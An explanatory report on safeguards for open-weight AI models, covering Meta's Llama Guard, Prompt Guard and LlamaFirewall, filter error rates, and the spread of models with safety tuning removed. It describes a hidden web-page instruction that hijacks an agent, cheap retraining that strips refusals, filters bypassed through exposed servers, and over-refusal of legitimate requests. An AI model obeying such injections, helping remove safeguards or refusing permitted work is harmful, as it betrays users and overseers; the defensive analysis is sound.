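A warning of this kind would not have helped in the best-known recent dispute, because the company never named the parent model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn intercepted the editor's traffic and found an internal model name that began with "kimi-k2p5".

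Cursor soon confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to credit the base next time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company extended Kimi K2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on code.

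It is less certain whether Cursor broke a licence. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Kimi's licence, a modified version of MIT, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The Russian site vc.ru says the revenue threshold is monthly, but Cursor would have passed it either way, since Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* put its revenue at over $2 billion a year. vc.ru also quotes a since-deleted post in which a Moonshot researcher accused Cursor of ignoring the licence and not paying.

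Moonshot's official account was friendlier, saying it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation and that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a hosting provider. A private agreement can replace the public terms, so Cursor may not have owed any public credit. The researcher may not have known about the arrangement when he complained.

Moonshot got its credit within days through publicity. Public pressure suits the display rule because the rule covers the product's interface, whether or not users receive a copy of the model, and anyone could open the editor and see that the name was missing. Even so, outsiders discovered the parent model only because Cursor had left its name in an internal label. A ban on military planning would be much harder to enforce this way, since a company's screens might show which model it uses without showing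 what the model is helping to plan.

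## What do responsible-use guides and companion safeguard models do?

Use restrictions don't help a deployer build a safe product. Suppose a consumer-advice charity wants a chatbot that helps people recognise scams. It may have received Meta's full licence and intend to follow it, but it still has to decide what the chatbot should refuse, test it, and catch bad answers before anyone reads them. Meta offers a written guide to the whole process and free filters for catching bad answers.

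### What the guide asks of a deployer

Meta wrote in its first Responsible Use Guide, for Llama 2, that developers who build on a model "play a critical role" in creating and deploying products responsibly. The Llama 3.1 edition, *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), divides their work into four stages.

The charity would start by deciding what the chatbot is for, assessing how it could affect users and others, and writing a content policy on what it may produce. As a baseline for the policy, Meta's *Developer use guide resources* suggests a list from MLCommons, an industry group that sets AI benchmarks. The list covers 13 kinds of harm, from violent crime to false information about elections.

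Meta warns that, under any content policy, a model will refuse some requests it should answer and answer some it should refuse, and it uses scams as its example. If someone asks how a Ponzi scheme works, the model can refuse, which helps nobody, or explain it in full, which might help a fraudster. A model strict enough to refuse most fraudsters will also refuse some people who want to protect themselves from identity theft. Meta thinks avoiding this trade-off is "probably impossible" and leaves the developer to choose the balance. The charity would lean towards answering, since explaining scams is its job.

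The second stage is fine-tuning. Meta recommends using training data that represents the product's users, then testing the model by having people with varied backgrounds try to provoke bad answers. It advises against removing every problematic example from the data, because the model may then fail to recognise unsafe content. A small charity would probably skip this stage and rely on Meta's existing safety tuning.

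The third stage adds system-level safeguards. A deployer can filter what users type, write fixed replies to certain questions, and filter what the model produces. The simplest output filter is a list of banned phrases, but Meta points out that a word can be sexual in one setting and medical in another. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, takes more work to build but can judge the meaning of a whole passage.

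Finally, the deployer should tell users about the system's risks and limits, never imply that it is human, and let them report bad answers. Staff should then read the reports and a sample of other conversations.

Meta also advises developers to vet any outside service they connect to the model, and to take care with languages, because Llama 3.1 can write in languages for which Meta never tuned its safety. In September 2024 Meta cautioned that the two smallest Llama 3.2 models would not suit every use. It later renamed its guide the Developer Use Guide and, for Llama 4, added advice on reasoning and on agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks.

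Most of this guidance is phrased as things developers "should" do or "consider". Meta occasionally writes "must", as when it tells developers to make sure a model fully supports any language they use it in, but it sets no failure rate above which a product should not be released. Critics called the Llama 2 guide insufficient, according to Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023). Some vagueness is unavoidable, since an anti-scam charity and a games studio need different content policies. But Meta could have set minimum tests for any chatbot to pass before launch, and it left those to the developer too.

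### The advice for Muse Glimmer

Meta's advice for its August 2026 open-weight model is much shorter. In *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, Meta "strongly" recommends that developers build the model into a larger system, with extra guardrails that fit what the system is for, rather than deploy it on its own. For agents, Meta suggests asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. The Apache 2.0 licence doesn't make these recommendations binding.

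Meta's own test results give a reason to follow the advice. On Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents, 28.4% of attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

The Muse Glimmer card doesn't name any guardrails for deployers to use, whereas Meta's resources page for Llama names three. Meta writes that it tested Muse Glimmer with "those safeguards" for filtering prompts and responses but doesn't identify them, so a deployer can't rebuild the system that Meta tested. Deployers can find the Llama tools on Meta's developer site, listed under "Safety" on the same menu as Muse Glimmer.

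### How Llama Guard classifies a message

The best known of these tools is Llama Guard, part of Meta's Purple Llama project. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained why Meta did not simply recommend existing moderation tools, such as OpenAI's moderation API or Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Those tools didn't distinguish between a user's question and an AI's answer, each enforced a fixed policy, and deployers couldn't retrain them because access was only through an API.

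Llama Guard is itself a language model, which Meta fine-tuned for a single task. Whenever the deployer's software wants a message checked, it sends Llama Guard a text with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's responses
- a numbered list of harm categories, with descriptions of what is and isn't acceptable
- the conversation
- the required format for the answer

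Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed on the next line by the codes of the categories involved. In Meta's example for the latest version, a question about how to make a bomb produces "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

Llama Guard should judge a user's question and the AI's answer separately, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the answer unsafe.

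The one-word verdict also contains a score. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Llama Guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability it gives to "unsafe" at that point can serve as a score between 0 and 1:

score = P(first token is "unsafe")

The deployer blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a message scores 0.62. Software that picks the more likely word would block it, but a charity that blocks only at 0.8 or above would let it through.

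That score covers the whole list of categories. To get a score for one category, the deployer lists only that category and runs Llama Guard again. The charity could then be strict about self-harm and relaxed about fraud, but it would need an extra run for each category it wants to treat separately.

The first Llama Guard had six categories. Llama Guard 4 has 14, 13 of which follow the MLCommons list. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines them roughly as follows.

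| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Enabling or endorsing violence against people or animals |
| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, drug and weapons offences, hacking |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Describing or encouraging the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | False claims likely to injure a living person's reputation |
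| S6 | Specialised advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; claims that dangerous things are safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal information that could put someone at risk |
| S8 | Intellectual property | Content that may infringe somebody's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and large explosive weapons |
| S10 | Hate | Demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability |
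| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | Wrong information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Attempts to attack the system that runs the model's code |

Llama Guard's categories omit some uses that Llama's acceptable-use policy prohibits, such as running a power grid, military planning and passing off output as human-written. Llama Guard judges the content of a message, and a request to summarise a maintenance manual looks the same whether it comes from an airline or an air force. A deployer could therefore filter every message and still breach the policy, or let its users breach it.

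### Fitting the categories to a product

With the standard list, Llama Guard might flag the charity's chatbot for giving specialised advice (S6) when it gives people information about investments and their legal rights. The simplest remedy is to delete S6 from the list before sending it, or to rewrite the description to allow general information.

To help the original model cope with such changes, Inan and colleagues trained it to judge a message only against the list of categories it receives. In some training examples, they removed a random selection of the categories that the conversation didn't violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers.

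A deployer can also add two to four examples for each category, including harmless ones that almost fall into it. Inan and colleagues tested these methods on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, explained below, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus examples. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856. The gains are small and come from a single dataset, but rewriting a prompt takes very little work.

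The last option is to fine-tune Llama Guard on the deployer's own labelled messages. Inan and colleagues tested fine-tuning on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and AI systems. They found that Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Meta publishes notebooks for this kind of tuning, but the charity might still struggle because someone has to label the messages.

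### From the first Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4

To make the original training data, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic and used a Llama model to write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's expert testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues used three-quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs down.

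They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message usually raises recall and reduces precision. The area combines the results at every threshold into one number, and a perfect filter scores 1.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation API | Perspective API |
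|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's labelled prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard has a large lead on Meta's test set partly because Meta's testers labelled the messages by Meta's own categories. OpenAI's tool had no category for guns, for example, and scored 0.035 on prompts about them. Llama Guard has no lead on OpenAI's dataset. ToxicChat is the fairest test because none of the three tools had trained on it, and all of them did much worse there.

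Some of the test categories were also tiny. Only 89 of the 13,997 prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, so the test portion would have held about 22 of them. A score based on 22 prompts is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a helpline.

According to the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta*, Llama Guard 2 adopted an early version of the MLCommons hazard categories, and Meta presented it as a starting point that would not suit everyone. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a third version trained on additional human and synthetic data, with support for eight languages. For a separate version that handled images, either people or Llama 3.1 405B labelled the training samples, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. Labelling with a model saves human effort, but the filter may learn that model's mistakes.

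Llama Guard 4 replaced both the text and image versions in 2025. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, in which each layer has one component that processes every token and sixteen specialised ones that each process only some tokens. Meta removed the specialised components and fine-tuned the rest on about three times as much text as image data. The model has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card.

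Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on responses from an in-house test set. The last column compares its catch rate with that of the corresponding Llama Guard 3 model.

| Test material | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 points |
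| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 points |

These results are modest. Llama Guard 4 missed nearly a third of the unsafe English responses and more than half of those in the other languages, including Hindi, Spanish and Thai. The 20-point gain on inputs with several images is also less impressive than it looks, because the older model processed only the last image.

The figures are averages that weight the first 13 categories equally, so a deployer's results will depend on which kinds of harm it encounters. Meta warns that the defamation, intellectual property and elections categories can require up-to-date facts that the filter lacks, and recommends more complex systems for products where these categories matter a lot.

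Upgrading has other drawbacks. Mozilla.ai's software for running such filters supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4 because of the newer model's image-processing software, according to its *Llama Guard* page. Llama Guard 4 is also covered by the Llama 4 licence. Read literally, the EU limit on multimodal models applies to it, so a German company could download Muse Glimmer but would have no right to run Meta's newest filter alongside it. The text-only Llama Guard 3 8B avoids this problem.

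The licence's indemnity also covers the filter, even when a claim arises from something the filter missed.

### Prompt Guard, Code Shield and LlamaFirewall

Llama Guard checks whether a message is about something harmful, while Prompt Guard checks whether a text is an attempt to manipulate the model. The attempt can come from a user who wants the model to ignore its rules, or from instructions hidden in a web page or document. The second kind, called indirect prompt injection, matters most for agents, because an agent might act on the instructions. One version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, about 140 times fewer than Llama Guard 4, which makes it practical for a deployer to run on every document an agent opens.

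Code Shield uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for security flaws in code that a model has written. It is most useful to well-intentioned people, such as a programmer who asks for a login page and would not notice that the model's version lets strangers in.

In 2025 Meta combined Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield in a framework for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Prompt Guard 2 as clearly state of the art at detecting jailbreaks, and Code Shield as fast and easy to extend. The framework also adds Agent Alignment Checks, in which a model reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has been manipulated or has drifted from the user's goal. *LlamaFirewall* calls these checks experimental but reports that they prevented indirect injections better than earlier methods in general scenarios. Their effectiveness depends on how accurately the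 written reasoning reflects what the agent is doing.

Meta also gives deployers tests for some of these problems. *Llama Protections* describes the CyberSecEval tests, which measure how often a model writes insecure code, is manipulated by prompt injection or helps with cyberattacks. Deployers can also use a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous to measure how often a model refuses unnecessarily.

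Meta accepts that no single guardrail prevents every risk, and people who try to get past these filters sometimes succeed. Meta therefore encourages deployers to combine all its tools with others suited to their product.

### One request through all the filters

Suppose the charity has installed everything and left it switched on. A caseworker pastes in the address of an investment website and asks the assistant to check whether it is a scam and, if so, add it to the charity's database.

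The charity's software first sends the request to Prompt Guard, which finds no attempt at manipulation. Llama Guard then checks it against the charity's edited list of categories and returns "safe". The main model receives the request only after both checks. It responds by calling for the website to be opened, and the software runs the page's text through Prompt Guard before passing it to the model.

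Suppose the site's owner has hidden a line in the page telling AI systems to describe the company as fully licensed. If Prompt Guard detects it, the software can discard the page and warn the caseworker. If Prompt Guard misses it, the model may start treating the instruction as part of its task. Agent Alignment Checks may still detect the problem, since the model's reasoning may show that it is now trying to promote the company, which the caseworker never asked for.

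If the model concludes that the site is a scam, it writes a short piece of code to update the database. Code Shield may flag this code if it copies text from the website straight into a database command, a common mistake that could let the site's owner tamper with the records. If the change can't be reversed, the charity could also follow the Muse Glimmer advice and ask the caseworker to approve it.

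Finally, Llama Guard checks the answer before the caseworker sees it. It might flag the answer as defamation because the answer accuses a named company of fraud. Llama Guard can't reliably verify the accusation. A charity that exists to expose scams would probably remove that category too and ask a person to check accusations before publishing them.

The charity's own software has to act on each verdict by blocking the message, trying again or alerting someone. This one request also needed at least two runs of a 12-billion-parameter model and one run of a model that reads the reasoning.

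A deployer can save money by using Llama Guard only on inputs or only on outputs. Filtering inputs catches problems before the main model runs, while filtering outputs lets the model try to answer a worrying question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs reduced unsafe results more than filtering outputs did, but it also led to more refusals. The charity has good reason to prefer output filtering because many of its users' questions mention crimes.

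### What the error rates mean for 100,000 requests

In a hypothetical example, a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. If 1% of the charity's requests in this example are harmful, 100,000 requests would include 1,000 harmful ones and 99,000 harmless ones.

- The filter catches 900 harmful requests (90% of 1,000).
- It misses the other 100.
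- It wrongly blocks 1,980 harmless requests (2% of 99,000).

The filter blocks 2,880 requests, of which only 900 (31%) are harmful. Most of the blocked requests are harmless because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many mistaken blocks.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harm is. If h is the harmful share of requests, c the catch rate and w the rate of wrong blocks, then:

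share of blocks that are correct = (h × c) / (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

With the same filter, 83% of blocks would be correct if 10% of requests were harmful, and 98% if half were. Nearly half the prompts in the original Llama Guard test set were unsafe, so a filter's precision on such a test set can be far higher than on an ordinary product's traffic.

The next table adds two rows that use Meta's published rates for Llama Guard 4. In the final row, the charity raises the threshold of the invented filter, which then catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

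| Filter | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4, English | 690 | 310 | 10,890 | 6% |
| Llama Guard 4, seven other languages | 430 | 570 | 2,970 | 13% |
| Invented rates, higher threshold | 700 | 300 | 495 | 59% |

The Llama Guard 4 rows are only a rough guide, because Meta measured those rates on responses rather than requests, and its safe examples may be harder to judge than everyday messages. The true number of false alarms could be much lower. Still, the calculation suggests that a deployer should try the filter on its own traffic before letting it block people automatically.

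Missed requests do not necessarily cause harm, since they go to the main model, whose safety tuning may lead it to refuse, but a wrong block always does some harm. The charity could ask volunteers to review the flagged messages instead of blocking them, but at a minute each, 2,880 messages would take 48 hours.

Adding a second filter also blocks more harmless requests. If the charity used two filters with the invented rates and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 harmful requests would get past both, but together the filters would block about 3,920 harmless ones. In practice, two filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would catch fewer of the first one's misses.

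The best threshold depends on the product. The developer of a chatbot for teenagers with eating disorders might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous answer, but the scam charity would fail its users if it refused one in fifty harmless questions.

### Comparing Meta's filters with others

Other developers make similar filters, but deployers have little neutral evidence for choosing between them. Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 tests because their models usually follow different safety policies, which in its view ruled out a direct comparison. It compared the image version of Llama Guard 3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model rather than a rival filter, which it prompted with the MLCommons hazard list. Meta again used its own test set.

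Developers of rival filters also publish favourable results. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, 2025) presents 34,248 labelled conversations between people and language models for training safeguard models, with 12 main harm categories and nine subcategories. People labelled the data with help from a "jury" of several language models. Ghosh reports that small models trained on this set with little compute performed competitively with leading safety models trained on much larger datasets whose terms rule out commercial use, though the dataset's creators ran this evaluation themselves. For a company that wants to train its own filter, commercial rights to the data may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

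Meta's objection to direct comparisons is partly valid. If one filter counts erotica as unsafe and another doesn't, whoever designs the test has to choose one of those definitions. But a deployer such as the charity only needs to know which filter works best under its own content policy, and it can give that policy to any filter that accepts custom categories.

In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta recommends that deployers build test sets for their own use, which is difficult when harmful messages are rare. If 1% of the charity's messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. On average, a filter that catches 90% of harmful messages would flag nine of them and one that catches 70% would flag seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charity would need to collect several hundred harmful messages separately to measure the catch rate, and keep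 the random sample to measure false alarms.

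## Do optional safeguards matter once users can retrain the model?

The value of an optional safeguard depends on who runs the model. The scam-advice charity filters its chatbot because it wants the answers to be safe. A fraudster can download the same model, leave out the filter and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. A hobbyist may not know the filter exists.

| Deployer | What an optional filter does | What the default safety tuning does |
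|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with some hostile users | Stops part of the harm, at the cost of computing time and some wrong refusals | Stops part of the harm, unless the deployer's own fine-tuning weakens it |
| Careless | Nothing, because the deployer never installs it | Provides the only protection |
| Hostile | Nothing, and costs nothing, because the deployer leaves it out | Causes a short delay, until the deployer retrains the model or finds a copy that someone else has retrained |

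"Hostile" here means hostile to the safeguard, so a novelist who retrains a model to write violent scenes belongs in the same row as the fraudster, even though she means no harm.

### What a cooperative deployer gains

Someone using a charity's chatbot built on an open-weight model doesn't have the model's weights, so she can't retrain it or switch off its filter. She can only reword her request until something gets through. The filter therefore works against her just as it would on a closed model.

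When Meta released Llama 3.1, its researchers asked the models for help with cyberattacks, with and without the Llama Guard 3 filter screening both requests and answers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). The filter cut the rate of harmful help by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and by 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. In another test, they asked for code that would attack the computer running it, and the largest model complied 1% of the time without the filter and 0% with it.

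Filtering both prompts and answers also made the system refuse 10% of a set of borderline but legitimate requests, compared with almost none without the filter. Screening only the answers reduced this to 2%. The attacks were simple, each a single prompt with no tricks and no second attempt. Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to find ways around both the filter and the model's own refusals, so a persistent user would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

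A fraudster whom the charity's chatbot turns away can also run his own model, so the filter may only have kept him from using the charity's computers. This is a serious objection when the harm falls on strangers and any copy of the model would work equally well, as with scam emails.

The argument that users can retrain the model has much less force where the harm depends on the charity's own system. Hidden instructions on a web page can corrupt the charity's database only if its assistant reads them, and a pensioner who gets dangerous advice gets it from the chatbot she trusted. Nobody can cause these harms by downloading another copy of the model. Wan and colleagues call hidden instructions the largest realistic security risk for applications built on language models, and report that Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of them in their test while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. Filters therefore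 protect the deployer and its users more than they protect people outside the system.

### What a careless deployer gets

Llama Guard has no effect until someone installs it, a complaint Transformer made about Meta's "safety layer" in 2024. The complaint applies to other developers too. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two filter models that judge messages against whatever policy the deployer writes, and OpenAI left developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts.

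That leaves the careless deployer with the refusals already in the model, which are a real benefit if the model he downloads still has them, but some popular downloads don't. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to a model without refusals. About 30% relied on a single family of models. 10a Labs attributes that family's success mainly to its listing in the catalogue of Ollama, a software tool that lets developers install it with one command.

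10a Labs regards the missing safeguards as a deliberate choice by the people who built these projects. But if the model family is popular because it is convenient, as 10a Labs also says, some builders may have chosen the model that was easiest to install and given its refusals little thought.

Defaults are especially important because downloads are concentrated in a few models. According to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads. A few dozen organisations could therefore improve protection for most careless deployers by changing what comes with the standard download, even if those deployers never read a guide.

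### How cheaply a hostile deployer can remove safety tuning

Transformer reported in 2024 that removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200. Larger models probably cost more to retrain, but only one person has to pay because everyone else can download the result.

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models. These figures are approximate because they count pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and because 10a Labs used a language model to sort them.

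Modifying the models has also become easier. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. After someone released a tool that automated the process, the rate rose to about 338, and the number of people who had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for about 30% of the modified models, so people modify permissively licensed models as well as those whose terms forbid it.

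Takedowns have limited effect because the copies spread so widely. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly published by people who had no part in making the original. One account that had published 11% of all the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other accounts and sites still carry versions of the same originals. Lin and colleagues, whose 2025 count covered an earlier period, found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.52% of the models in their collection as not suitable for all audiences.

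10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that depends on the missing safeguards. It classed the rest, including general chatbots and document-processing programs, as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had earlier classed about 6% of a smaller sample as malicious. Different definitions may explain the gap as much as any change in behaviour.

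Some of the demand for models without safeguards is openly commercial. Venice.ai, which sells API access to 144 models, paid for a version of a Mistral model retrained to remove refusals. This version reportedly refuses 2.2% of the requests in the company's test. Venice.ai's customers want a model without safety tuning, and a better filter or clearer guide from Mistral would not change that.

Optional safeguards therefore have almost no effect on hostile users. Including a filter in the release neither hinders nor helps a hostile deployer. The one exception is a hostile customer who rents a model from a hosting provider, since the provider can run a filter that the customer can't remove.

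### Well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

A cooperative deployer can weaken a model's safety tuning by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues further trained a conversational Llama 2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless, widely used examples. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, though the increase was smaller than when the training examples were harmful.

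Unlike the fraudster, who wants the refusals gone, the charity would be dismayed to learn that fine-tuning on a few thousand of its old advice emails had weakened them. It would also be following Meta's guidance, which presents fine-tuning as a normal stage in building a product.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face. Another 16% went to models that someone had pretrained further. These shares may include developers' own conversational versions, which usually add safety tuning, so they don't show how many downloads went to models with weakened refusals.

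The possibility of retraining gives the charity more reason to use a filter. Llama Guard is a separate model, so fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the charity tests 500 harmful requests. The original chatbot answers 20 of them, and the fine-tuned one answers 100. A filter that catches 70% of harmful answers, close to Meta's figure for Llama Guard 4 in English, would leave 30. The filter would make up for most of the lost safety. Without it, the fine-tuned chatbot would answer five times as many harmful requests as the original.

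The exercise also shows that a careful deployer should run the same harmful requests before and after every round of fine-tuning. A deployer that tests only whether the new model gives better advice on scams could easily miss a drop in refusals, because the model may refuse less even as its knowledge of scams improves.

### How many deployers use safeguards?

Evidence on the adoption of safety filters is mostly indirect, and download counts are hard to interpret. Hugging Face gives each model's total downloads without a historical breakdown, as *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* notes, so a high figure may reflect interest that ended years ago. A download also doesn't show whether anyone switched the filter on. A bank might download Llama Guard once and screen millions of messages with it, while an automated test might download it every night without screening any.

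Counts for models without refusals have similar problems. The models that Lin and colleagues collected had about 179 million downloads, an average of 15,461 each, but a single Mistral base model accounted for about a ninth of the total.

Scans of the public internet show careless deployment more directly. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, reports a scan with Censys that found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Llama was the most common model family on them, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma2.

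Fewer hosts were available at any one time than the headline number. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. An attacker could rely on a core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, which accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings.

Ollama is safe by default because it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and the rest of the internet can't reach it unless someone changes one setting. Good defaults therefore protect careless deployers only until they change them, perhaps to use the model from a phone, without realising who else can now use it.

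An exposed server can also let outsiders bypass the owner's filter. If the charity's software checks messages with Llama Guard before passing them to the main model, a stranger who contacts the main model directly bypasses that check. A survey would count the charity as having a filter, even though outsiders could use its model without one. This matters more because over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which may let a model run code or reach other systems.

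SentinelLABS identified at least 201 hosts whose standing instructions explicitly removed the safety guardrails. That is roughly one host in 870, but the true share must be higher because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the machines. Telling a model to ignore its safety training isn't the same as retraining it, and the count doesn't show whether the models obeyed. It would also miss a host that ran a retrained model with ordinary instructions.

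The scan also doesn't establish who these deployers are. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on the kind of network that supplies home broadband. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, the same share as on the large cloud companies' networks. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of hosts. Hobbyists probably run a large share of the hosts, but some of the machines in commercial data centres must belong to companies that could have afforded better protection.

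### Meta's expectation of guardrails everywhere

Wan and colleagues, who tested the Llama 3 models in 2024, wrote that they expected developers to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments of Llama 3 or other LLMs". In their summary, they reported that the models complied with clearly malicious prompts, and with requests to run malicious code, at rates of 1% to 26%. Transformer compared the two statements and called the expectation wishful thinking.

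The 26% is the top of a range that covers several models and two kinds of test, so it doesn't mean that Llama 3 agreed to a quarter of everything criminals might ask. Meta measured it on the models without filters. In the cyberattack test, Llama 3 refused about as often as comparable models, and it refused serious requests, such as those about gaining control of a system, more often than minor ones. Transformer itself accepted that people could also get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to misbehave.

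The sentence about guardrails is sensible advice, but it was an implausible prediction when Meta published it, because Llama Guard was optional. A deployer in the middle row of the table would have run the model at the rates Meta measured.

Even full adoption would have left considerable risk. If a model complied with 26 of 100 malicious prompts and a filter halved that, it would still comply with 13. The paper's proposed remedies also assume a willing deployer, because they rely on "benign cloud hosting services" to monitor customers and add filters. The paper therefore shows that a cooperative deployer can reduce the risk, but not that the risk will be small once the weights are public.

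Meta may have been wrong to count a safeguard towards the safety of the release when nothing ensured that the safeguard would be in place. The more cautious approach is to assess how dangerous the model is without it.

### Testing the model as deployers will have it

A developer can test three things before it publishes weights:

- the model with filters around it, which is what a cooperative deployer should end up with
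- the model alone, which is what a careless deployer runs
- a version retrained to be as harmful as possible, which is what a hostile deployer could make

Only the last test reveals much about the risk from a hostile deployer, and any reassurance it gives has to come from an estimate of what the model can do rather than from its refusals. Wan and colleagues took a similar approach to one danger to the public, testing whether Llama 3 could write convincing phishing messages. They used versions trained to help with everything, so that safety tuning wouldn't hide the models' abilities. Human graders gave the largest model an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. Meta concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to add to the risk from models that people could already use, though the human check involved only four graders and ten test cases for each model.

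OpenAI applied the approach more broadly to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release. Özcan and colleagues report that the company delayed the model in July for extra safety testing and trained a version to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI decided that even this version wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available, and went ahead with the release. Hundreds of versions with the safety behaviour removed have appeared since, as OpenAI had assumed would happen when it ran the test.

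Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such a comparison keeps shifting. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of individually reasonable decisions could greatly increase risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. The objection is sound, but it applies to the choice of threshold rather than the test, because a developer could retrain its model in the same way and compare the result with a fixed limit.

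A model's risk rating can depend on whether it is tested with safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a closed model that Meta offers through its own chat service. Without safeguards, Meta couldn't rule out that the model posed a "high" chemical and biological risk. With them, Meta rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. The lower rating is reasonable for a service that Meta controls, but it wouldn't apply to published weights, because people who downloaded them could run the model without the safeguards.

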